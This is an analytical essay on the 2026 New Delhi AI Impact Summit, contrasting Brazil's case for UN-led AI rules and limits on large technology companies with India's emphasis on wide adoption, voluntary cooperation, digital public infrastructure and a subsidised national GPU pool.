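# The Global South and Brazil's agenda at the 2026 New Delhi AI summit

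## The New Delhi summit and the dispute over who should govern AI

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global summits and the first held in a developing country. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official aim, which was to "give voice to the Global South", a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended to argue for AI rules led by the United Nations and for limits on large technology companies.

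The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed by the evening of its publication. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not use the terms "Global South" or "developing countries" or mention the United Nations. Brazil endorsed it anyway, reportedly after some reluctance from Lula. It did so partly because of the kind of meeting these summits are, and because an endorsement commits a country to little.

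### From safety to adoption

The British government started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and France and India co-hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. The number of participating countries grew from about 28 at Bletchley Park to more than 100 in Paris, according to an online overview, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

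As the summits grew, their subject changed, and so did the promises that AI companies made. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. In New Delhi in 2026, they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. The think tank IAPS calls this a retreat in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though it adds that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

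*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the shift to demand: much of the world wants to use AI and fears that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut it out. Deshmukh and colleagues see a dilution of the summits' original purpose, with the agenda changing to suit individual governments and companies. Both explanations can be true, because the summits have no permanent secretariat or charter to keep the agenda consistent. *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Brazilian digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, explains that each host picks the theme. Hosts also use the event to promote their own priorities, and India's was the spread of AI for economic development. Switzerland will choose the theme of the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

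### Who came to New Delhi

Attendance was very large, although the counts differ. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian government's e-governance division, NeGD, gives a figure of about 600,000 people in person and more than 900,000 online views. *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026), from the state broadcaster News On AIR, reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, spoke of more than 500,000 visitors at the closing press conference. Brookings uses 300,000. These figures are poor guides to diplomatic weight because they include visitors to a trade exhibition with more than 850 exhibitors. Some attendees quoted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) said they saw fewer policymakers than at earlier summits.

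The best evidence of which governments were represented is the Indian foreign ministry's list of the twenty leaders due to attend, which the High Commission of India in Colombo published as *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Eleven were from Europe. Two were from Africa, the prime minister of Mauritius and the vice-president of Seychelles. Lula was the only president from the Americas, alongside vice-presidents from Bolivia and Guyana. The leaders of China, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia were not on the list, though all four countries belong with Brazil and India to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Lula therefore had few other heads of government from the developing world to rally in person, if he hoped to do so.

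Attendance below that level was broader. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026) counted 45 ministerial delegations and about 100 countries, while The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) puts the number of participating countries at about 118. African experts had also taken part in the working groups that prepared the summit, but Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an assessment for the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA, found a "stark representation gap" at the event itself.

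Neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, sent its head of government. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, who addressed the plenary, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China's delegation was smaller than the one in Paris, though Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, slightly overstated its absence by calling it "all but absent", given Chen's speech. The dates were one likely reason for the smaller delegation, as the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year and at the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the same White House office, criticised this timing at the summit, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global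 AI summit circuit*.

By contrast, many company leaders attended, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nelson pointed out that the organisers had opened the summit to the public for the first time but kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives appeared.

The main events of the week were these:

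- **16 February:** The summit opened. Officials from Indonesia, Uganda and Ghana spoke about shared learning, compatible regulation and joint infrastructure, as Adhana (2026) reported in *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026*.
- **19 February:** The leaders spoke, among them the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Lula, whose call for UN-led rules is the subject of New Kerala's *Lula Calls for UN-Led AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination*. The declaration bears this date.
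- **20 February:** India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, as Fortune (2026) reported the same day. Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.
- **21 February:** India published the declaration late in the evening, a day later than many had expected. Brazil and India signed cooperation agreements, including one on critical minerals.

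### Sovereignty, and two ways of making rules

Much of the argument in New Delhi was about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the digital data, infrastructure, technology and rules it depends on. At a discussion that the Inter-American Dialogue summarised in *AI in the Global South*, Beatriz Vasconcellos divided the idea for Brazil into sovereignty over data, operations, technology and governance. A country can have some of these without the others. For example, it might store its citizens' records at home, but on servers that a foreign company runs.

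That looseness let governments with quite different aims praise sovereignty without agreeing on policy. IAPS found three meanings in the speeches. For India, sovereignty meant building its own AI capability, and for France it meant independence from concentrated technological power. Kratsios used the word to mean that countries should own and use the best technology available, which in practice would be American.

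Lula objected mostly to the summit's outcome on governance, the fourth of Vasconcellos's parts, where the choice is between two models. In multilateral governance, states make the rules, formally as equals and usually through the United Nations. In multistakeholder governance, states, companies and civil society work out rules or norms together.

A UN General Assembly vote in New York on 12 February, one week before the leaders' speeches, illustrates the multilateral model. The Assembly was appointing 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed with 117 votes in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel,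 Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only states could vote, and each had one vote, so the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, could not block the appointments. The decision settled the panel's membership for all member states, including the two that opposed it, but it does not oblige any government to act on the panel's annual reports. Multilateral governance can produce binding rules through treaties, but most of what the General Assembly does falls well short of that.

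The usual example of the other model is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its board makes decisions after consulting companies, technical experts, users and governments. Governments advise the board through a committee, but the board can reject their advice. ICANN's contracts bind the companies that sell domain names to its rules. James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026) that this arrangement led to capture by American technology companies and left states with no active voice. The claim that states have no active voice goes too far, given the advisory committee. Görgen is more convincing when he argues that most developing countries would be minor participants in AI governance if taking part depends on computing power, data and talent worth billions of dollars.

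Defenders of the multistakeholder model can answer that the companies have the expertise and will have to carry out any agreement. They can also point out that one vote per country gives Brazil formal equality with the United States but no leverage over an American company. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that development of the most advanced systems is so concentrated, mostly in the United States, that nothing forces a global conversation.

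The New Delhi summit fitted neither model neatly. Only governments and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and companies made their promises in a separate document. But the meeting was held outside the UN, executives had far better access than civil society, and the declaration commends "multistakeholder engagement". Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, reads that phrase as endorsing the model Brazil had come to argue against.

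### How a summit declaration comes about

The host of a summit drafts the declaration. Officials in the invited governments comment on it over the following weeks, the host revises it, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. Leaders rarely negotiate the wording themselves. Civil society has little part in this stage; Data Privacy Brasil complained before the New Delhi summit that outside groups had no clear way to influence the text.

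An EU document shows that the declaration was almost final nine days before Lula spoke. On 10 February, officials in Brussels sent member states a draft already labelled "revised", under the title *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (Council of the EU, 2026). The published declaration differs only in corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, and in the list of endorsers, for which the draft had placeholders. Neither version mentions the UN or developing countries. Lula's speech could hardly have altered the text unless Brazil had been willing to reopen it with dozens of governments in the last days. Any serious attempt to get the UN into the declaration would have had to come in January or early February, among officials.

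The list of endorsers was still open during the summit. On 20 February Vaishnaw expected at least 70. The next day News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88. On 24 February the total reached 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By early March India's IT ministry counted 92, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026). Ghana, Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the Belgrade embassy's list of 89 endorsers, although Ghanaian and Ugandan officials had spoken on the opening day. These four countries did not necessarily disagree with the text, since a government could join late by telling India.

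The declaration is non-binding, though news reports often call the countries that endorsed it "signatories", which suggests a stronger commitment than they made. No parliament has to ratify it, and it has no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. Its specific initiatives are also optional for the endorsers. For instance, the declaration "takes note" of a charter on wider access to AI resources, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging the charter without joining it. According to LatestLY, only 22 countries supported the charter itself.

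The American endorsement is the best evidence of how little the declaration commits countries to. Kratsios told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", yet his government endorsed the declaration. So did Paraguay, the only other country to have voted against the UN panel nine days before the declaration came out. Brookings reads the American decision as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but Washington also had very little to object to, because the declaration's measures are voluntary.

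Brazil, too, took on no legal duty by endorsing the declaration, and it remained free to press for rules at the UN. But it passed up the plainest form of protest, which was to withhold its endorsement, as the United States had done in Paris a year earlier.

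## Brazil's case for UN-led rules and limits on big technology companies

Lula set out Brazil's position in a speech to the New Delhi summit on 19 February. He said that when few control the algorithms, the result is domination rather than innovation, a line the Brazilian presidency used in the headline of its own report, listed on Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026). The line is part of a longer argument that starts with how companies use data and ends with why the UN should lead on the rules.

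### The speech of 19 February

In a part of the speech that would have fitted any earlier AI summit, Lula said that powerful technologies can do good or harm, citing aviation, the atom, genetic engineering and the space race, according to the posts in Telangana Today's *Lula hails India AI summit, says digital world returns to homeland* (2026). He said AI could help industry, medicine, public services, and food and energy security. It could also feed hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and the killing of women, as ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reported.

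Lula's more distinctive argument was about ownership. He described algorithms as part of a "complex power structure" in which computing capacity, infrastructure and capital all count, and said that without collective action, AI would deepen existing inequalities. His main example was data. In the passage that Dias quotes, he said a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies "without equivalent return in value generation and income in our territories".

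In rough outline, Lula had in mind a process in which people in Brazil use a foreign company's service and leave behind a record of what they write, search for and buy. The company uses that record to improve its products, then sells them back to Brazilian users, businesses and ministries. Most of the profit, skilled jobs and intellectual property stay abroad. Three days later, in Planalto's *President Lula’s press statement and press conference in New Delhi*, he described a similar pattern in mining, though he did not mention data. He said Brazil had spent years exporting iron ore and buying back manufactured goods, and would not do the same with critical minerals.

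The argument is also weaker for data than for ore, because Brazil still has its data after a company copies it, while exported ore is gone. Users also get something in return, often a free service. Lula's claim is defensible in a narrower form, that the return is too small and that Brazil lacks the computing power and capital to profit from the same data. Even then, it is hard to say what an "equivalent" return would be, or whether taxes, licence fees or local investment would be the best way to collect it.

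The charge of "domination" is more about power than money. A company that runs infrastructure a country depends on can change its prices or conditions, and the country may have no other supplier. That is a reason to limit the power of large technology companies, but it does not explain why the UN should lead the effort, since a government worried about concentration could use its own competition law or build public alternatives.

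At the press conference, a journalist asked Lula whether middle powers should work together in response to American tariffs. Lula, a former union leader, replied, "You cannot allow a worker to negotiate alone with a company." He argued that a small country bargaining alone with a large one will almost always get the worse deal, so developing countries should negotiate as a bloc. He recalled snapping a single stick at factory gates, then failing to break a bundle. He was talking about trade, but he added that Latin American countries remain technologically dependent, and his reasoning applies fairly easily to AI.

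The comparison with a union supports a bloc of developing countries better than it supports the UN, because the UN's members include the United States, which corresponds to the employer. Lula still preferred the UN because it is universal. In his speech, he mentioned a Chinese initiative for an international AI cooperation organisation focused on developing countries and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies, but said neither could replace the UN.

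Both alternatives have obvious sponsors. A government that relies on the Chinese one risks appearing to side with China, and Lula said several times in New Delhi that Brazil did not want a new Cold War. Working through the UN lets Brazil avoid choosing a side. It also fits Brazil's older ambition for a permanent seat on the Security Council. At the same press conference, Lula asked why Brazil, India, Nigeria and others do not have one. Brazil would benefit from a stronger and more representative UN whatever happened with AI.

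Lula told the journalists that the UN "can produce excellent diagnoses, but it lacks the remedy", and that an organisation in that position loses credibility. He saw this as a reason to strengthen the UN, though someone less attached to it could see a reason to look elsewhere for rules.

### The same position at the G20 and BRICS

Brazil had been making this case for at least two years. In 2024 it chaired the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. According to Dias, Lula's government made digital inclusion and AI governance central to the G20's agenda and stressed that developing countries needed a meaningful say in how the world governs AI. The G20's advisory groups for civil society, trade unions, think tanks and women also issued a joint statement on AI during Brazil's presidency, according to Data Privacy Brasil.

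The position became more specific in 2025, when Brazil chaired BRICS. The group's leaders signed a separate declaration on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July. According to D'Auria's report for the Brazilian presidency of the group, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, the declaration gives guidelines for making access to the technology fair and open to all countries, whatever their level of development. Lula used sharper language, saying AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires".

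The leaders asked the UN to lead the writing of global AI rules and warned that, without fair governance, AI could widen the gap between developed and developing countries. In a passage that Data Privacy Brasil quotes, they wrote that the spread of separate initiatives "may aggravate existing asymmetries and the legitimacy gap" in digital governance. A small ministry with two or three people working on AI cannot send specialists to every summit, standards body and partnership, as a rich country can, so others settle the rules in its absence. By this reasoning, the AI summits, including the one in New Delhi, added to the problem, and a single forum with every country in it would make it easier to take part.

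As a BRICS member, India had backed the call for UN leadership seven months before it hosted a summit whose declaration left out the UN. The BRICS statement created no new body and imposed no duties, so India could support it in Rio and still pursue other priorities at home.

Brazil has been a leading voice on AI governance, and it owes a good deal of that record to holding the presidency of the G20 in 2024 and of BRICS in 2025. It put the subject on the agenda both times. When a journalist asked what Brazil would contribute to India's 2026 BRICS presidency, Lula said that the country in the chair defines the agenda and that "We do not negotiate the agenda." At the New Delhi summit, Brazil was a guest.

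### What Brazil means by sovereignty

Lula's demands covered several different things, and the four kinds of sovereignty that the Brazilian official Beatriz Vasconcellos distinguished help to separate them.

Health care is a useful case, because Brazil has a large public health system and its health minister, Alexandre Padilha, spoke at the summit of building a secure and sovereign environment for digital health, according to Udaya News. Suppose that a public hospital starts using a foreign company's AI system to read X-rays:

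- Data sovereignty would mean that Brazil decides who may use the patients' scans and on what terms. The company could not train its next commercial product on them without permission, and perhaps payment.
- Operational sovereignty would mean that the hospital can keep working if the company triples its price, withdraws the product or obeys a foreign government's order to cut Brazil off. Outside health care, Brazil already has something like this in Pix, the instant-payment system that its central bank runs.
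- Technological sovereignty would mean that Brazilian engineers can build such a system themselves, or at least inspect and alter the one they have.
- Governance sovereignty would mean that Brazilian authorities can set safety rules for the system and enforce them against a supplier with headquarters elsewhere.

Brazil is strongest on the last of these. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X across the country, and restored access in October after the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. The court did this without help from the UN. Brazil's market of more than 200 million people gave it leverage that most developing countries do not have.

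That leverage has limits even for Brazil. Blocking a social network inconveniences its users, but cutting off a cloud provider could halt work at the ministries and hospitals that run on its servers. A government with little operational or technological sovereignty will therefore hesitate to use the legal powers it has. UN rules might help with data and governance, for instance by giving smaller countries a common standard to cite. They would do much less for operational and technological sovereignty, which depend on money, engineers and hardware.

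### The AI plan and the bills before Congress

To address the need for money and hardware, Brazil's government launched the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024–2028 in July 2024. Planned spending is 23 billion reais, or about $4 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The plan includes a more powerful national supercomputer, AI models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data, worker training, and projects in public services and business. In Vasconcellos's terms, it is mostly an attempt to gain technological sovereignty.

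The sum could pay for useful public systems and keep skilled researchers in the country, but it would not make Brazil a rival to the leading American and Chinese developers. Lula's request for international rules makes more sense given that limit, because a country that expects to keep using other people's most advanced systems has a strong interest in the conditions attached to them.

The second part of the domestic agenda is a general law on AI, bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and puts extra duties on developers and users of high-risk systems. It would also require AI developers to pay creators whose protected work they use. Lula was referring to this requirement when he mentioned measures "to protect the Brazilian creative industry" in New Delhi.

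The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it slowed down. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on 9 June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote and wanted to talk with the Senate first. The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta had a practical reason to seek a deal first, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

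In July, in the last reported step, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a partial regulatory vacuum for companies, which still had to meet strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. Brazil therefore had binding AI rules on the use of manipulated content to distort elections, a subject Lula's government had stressed in New Delhi, but they came from the court rather than from the general law he had told Google's chief executive about.

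A separate bill, which the government sent to Congress in September 2025, deals more directly with the size of the companies. It would let Brazil's competition authority, CADE, place special obligations on the largest digital platforms before they have broken any competition law, instead of prosecuting abuses one at a time. This bill has also met resistance. Speakers at a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies asked for changes, according to the title of Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*.

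These delays weakened Brazil's negotiating position abroad because Lula was asking other governments to agree on limits that his own Congress had not yet enacted. The large companies that lobby against national rules can also lobby governments at the UN, and any treaty that placed obligations on Brazil would need the approval of the same Congress. These obstacles weaken one possible defense of Brazil's position, that it needs international rules because corporate lobbying makes national ones so hard to pass.

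### Dependence on the companies Lula criticises

Lula also met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day of his speech. According to Lula's account, quoted in Telangana Today, Pichai talked about the company's investments in Brazil, a new engineering centre in São Paulo and its partnerships with the public sector. Lula presented the national AI plan and his government's plan to attract investment in data centres. He also raised the bill before Congress and the risks of AI for women and girls. Google then "signalled its commitment to deepening its partnership with the Brazilian government".

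Critics say the meeting showed a gap between what Brazil says and what it does. Citing a 2025 study that she does not name, Dias points out that Brazil's public sector spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. She adds that data centres are an economic priority for Lula's government, despite complaints about secrecy and about their social and environmental effects.

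The spending figure is less damning than it looks, because it comes to under $60 million a year, which is small beside the AI plan. The difficulty of leaving matters more. If a ministry keeps its email, documents and records in one company's systems, moving them means retraining staff, converting files and risking a breakdown in services, even if the yearly bill is modest. The figure does not show how much of the spending goes to systems that are this hard to leave. It also covers only Google and leaves out what Brazil pays other foreign suppliers.

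Data centres are the harder case for the government. A data centre in Brazil brings construction work and some tax revenue, and makes it easier for Brazilian courts to reach the data inside. It does not give Brazil control of the chips, the software or the decisions about who may use them. Görgen writes in CircleID that a company can place its cloud service in a developing country and keep control of it. He also warns that investors may be overpaying for AI infrastructure, and that countries which borrow or give up revenue to attract it could be left with the debts if the boom ends.

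Congress faces the same tension between rules and investment. In June, while the AI bill waited, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reported that Ribeiro wanted priority for a separate bill of incentives for data centres, rather than adding the incentives to the AI bill. Separating the two makes some sense, because a dispute over tax breaks could delay the AI rules further. But Brazil could then offer companies the benefits first and settle their obligations later, when it would have less to bargain with.

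Lula came closest to answering the criticism at his press conference on 22 February. "Brazil does not have commercial preferences. Brazil has commercial interests", he said, and the country would do business with anyone as long as both sides gained. He was speaking about trade in general, after a passage on medical equipment, and did not mention Google. Still, the reply is coherent, because Lula objected to the terms on which American technology is supplied and never proposed that Brazil do without it.

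Lula criticised big technology companies in the plenary and also raised Brazil's AI bill in his meeting with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In his account of the meeting, he reported a promise of more business but no concessions from Google on data, payment to creators or his other complaints. Brazil could use its purchases to get better terms, for example by refusing contracts that let a supplier train models on public records or that make it expensive to switch suppliers. It could seek such terms through its AI plan, data-centre incentives and public procurement.

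Brazilian civil society groups would add that a better deal for the state may not benefit the public. Before the summit, Data Privacy Brasil asked for a debate on how the benefits of processing data return to the population. Lula spoke of value and income "in our territories", which a profitable data centre could provide without benefiting most Brazilians.

### The October 2026 election

Lula's agenda depended on his winning another term, which he did narrowly. In the first round, on 4 October, he won about 45% of the valid votes, and Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, won about 47%. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to the official tally in Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). CBS News' *Lula wins fourth term as Brazil's president, beating Flávio Bolsonaro in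 runoff* (2026) reported that the electoral court had announced that his lead was unassailable.

Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the election to be annulled. Officials had extended voting by two hours at the last minute, and chaos followed at some polling places that evening, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Lula's new four-year term begins on 5 January 2027.

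The election result allows Brazil to continue its foreign policy on AI. The president directs the country's diplomacy, so Lula can keep pressing for UN-led rules, and he will be in office when Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in 2027. Other governments can now expect Brazil's position to last more than a few months, which they could not assume in February, eight months before the election.

The domestic half of Brazil's agenda is less secure because voters also elected a conservative Congress, whose votes Lula will need to pass the AI bill and the digital markets bill. He promised on the night of his victory to work with it. Both bills could still pass, since the Senate approved the AI bill under an earlier Congress in which Lula's allies were also a minority. But to get a law, he may have to accept weaker duties for companies or more generous incentives for data centres.

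Lula's victory speech also shifted the emphasis from data, income and inequality, his main subjects in New Delhi, to foreign interference. Speaking in São Paulo, he called for stronger digital regulation because, he said, Brazil had just defeated foreign interference through digital platforms. He added that Brazil was no one's backyard, a phrase Latin American politicians usually aim at the United States. This argument may rally his supporters more easily than a complaint about who profits from data. It could also make the bills harder to pass, because opponents who reject the election result have little reason to accept his account of who interfered in it.

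## India's case for wide adoption and voluntary cooperation

Narendra Modi spoke on the same day as Lula and shared some of his worries. In his address, published in full in PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material" and must not become a monopoly. But he proposed a different remedy from Lula's, which was to spread the technology as widely as possible through open code and shared resources. He neither mentioned the UN nor asked for limits on any company.

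### Access first, rules later

Modi summed up India's position in an acronym, MANAV, which is also the Hindi word for "human". It covers ethical guidelines, transparent rules and oversight, national sovereignty, wide access, and AI that is lawful and verifiable. India's position thus includes rules, but most of his speech was about using AI. He said that some people see only fear in AI, whereas India sees "fortune".

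The case for putting access first is strongest in places that lack experts. A rich country that adopts AI a few years late loses some growth, but its people still have doctors, teachers and farm advisers. Where these are scarce, an adviser on a phone that speaks the local language may be the only one available. India's government recently launched such a tool, Bharat-VISTAAR, which *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) describes as combining a farmer's identity, crop practices and institutional knowledge. Early rules can also favour large companies, because a testing requirement that Google would easily meet could keep a small Indian developer out of the market.

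This argument's weakness is that the same farmer has little protection if the advice is wrong and the crop fails. People need rules about a tool's quality more when they have no alternative to it. Modi accepted part of this, since he called for AI that is safe for children and for global standards on labelling AI-generated content.

At home, India has started to move from widening access to AI towards regulating it. When it issued national AI governance guidelines in November 2025, the government said it did not need a law covering all sectors. On 8 October 2026, less than eight months after the summit, IT minister Vaishnaw said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he promised a consultation paper on safety and deepfakes within a month, but still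 wanted industry to take the main responsibility. Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

By 6 December, the consultation paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Vaishnaw's change of mind is consistent with the Indian position, which always left room for rules later. But it suggests that developing countries may not be able to postpone rules for as long as India's government assumed in February.

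### Why India preferred a voluntary text

At the summit, Vaishnaw said the world needed a broad consensus on using AI for social good, beyond regulation, according to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*. Any such consensus would have to include the United States and China. Together they control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. A strict agreement that both refused would bind only governments with about a tenth of that capacity. A voluntary one gives officials from both countries a shared text and a reason to keep meeting. India got endorsements from both countries, while France had failed to get one from the United States a year earlier.

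This reasoning is based on where the computers are, but governments can also regulate companies based on where their customers are. Brazil's Supreme Court did so when it blocked X. India, with 1.4 billion people, has even more leverage, and Anthropic said during the summit that India had become its second-largest market. A strict agreement among a few large developing countries could therefore affect American companies even if the United States didn't join. Small countries would gain less, unless companies chose to apply the same terms everywhere.

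India's approach also depends on whether voluntary promises become firmer over time. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan he hoped the companies' New Delhi commitments would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Several companies broke their Seoul promises, so the record so far is not encouraging. India's defenders can reply that the UN has not produced binding AI rules either, and that a weak agreement with everyone in it is easier to build on than a draft treaty that the main powers ignore. That is fair about treaties, but it does not explain why the declaration had to leave out the UN altogether.

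### Public systems, shared data and skills

India recommends a model to other countries that starts with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared, state-backed systems, such as identity and payments, on which companies and public agencies build services. India's identity system, Aadhaar, links a number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, so a bank can check who a customer is and open an account quickly. The Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, lets people move money between accounts at different banks through any approved app. A lender or welfare office can use both systems without building its own, and AI tools such as Bharat-VISTAAR are supposed to be a further layer.

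Other countries can copy much of this cheaply. The Philippines and Ethiopia, for example, have used MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in Bengaluru. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India's digital public infrastructure was "better than most of the developed world". But Mishra notes that Aadhaar has also cut some people off from food subsidies because they lacked an ID. A country that copies the system would need another way for such people to claim what they are owed.

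The second part of the model is shared data. AIKosh, a national platform, held 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models in February 2026, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. It had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, which is modest for a country of India's size. In October 2026 the IT ministry added a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy.

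India's government also counts skills as part of access. More than 2.65 million people had completed its introductory AI course by July 2026, and 27 data and AI labs had trained more than 2,500 students, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The number of students trained in the labs is a better indicator of whether India will have enough people to build and maintain AI systems, and it is still small.

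### The national compute pool

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the time. The largest share goes to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. The total budget is less than a third of the spending in Brazil's AI plan.

Private companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, bid to supply time on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so the government does not buy most of the chips itself. Start-ups, researchers and public agencies apply through an online portal and pay a subsidised price if approved. In March 2026 the pool had 38,231 GPUs at about ₹65 per GPU per hour, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The average lowest bid in the first three rounds was nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful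 GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The difference suggests that the state covers around ₹50 per GPU per hour.

Suppose a start-up wants to train a speech model in Odia, a language of eastern India, and needs 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours. At ₹65 an hour, it would pay about ₹3 million. Vaishnaw once gave a global market rate of about ₹259 for comparison, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. At that rate, the start-up would pay nearly ₹12 million. Market prices have changed since then, so the saving today may be larger or smaller, but a discount this large could easily decide whether a small company tries to train a model at all.

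The pool has been less busy than its size suggests. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running day and night would supply that many hours in about ten days. This comparison could make the pool look less busy than it is, because the total may leave out time reserved for companies training India's national models, and the pool's official size may include chips that suppliers have agreed to provide but not yet installed. In June 2025, only about 17,300 of 34,333 approved GPUs were in place, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

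A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world.

In the same month, other Indian companies complained that they could not get chips. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments company Juspay, had been told to expect to wait three to six months, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). One possible explanation is that companies like Juspay want chips under their own control, while the pool rents hours to approved applicants. Government bodies also accounted for 78 of the 190 projects the scheme had approved by March, compared with 46 for start-ups and small companies.

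The shortage complicates a popular criticism of the programme. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) cites an estimate that compute subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's budget. He argues that India should put more into data in its many languages, because computing gets cheaper without public help while nobody else will collect that data. He is probably right about the data, but long-run price falls do little to help a team that loses three months waiting for a chip in 2026.

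The ₹65 price is not available to other developing countries, because the subsidy is for Indian users. A start-up in Ghana could rent Indian capacity only at commercial rates. Ghana's government could copy the method instead, but that requires companies rich enough to buy thousands of chips in advance and a state that can guarantee them customers. In its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, India plans to buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders, a commitment few African governments could make alone.

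### Foreign companies and the investment pledges

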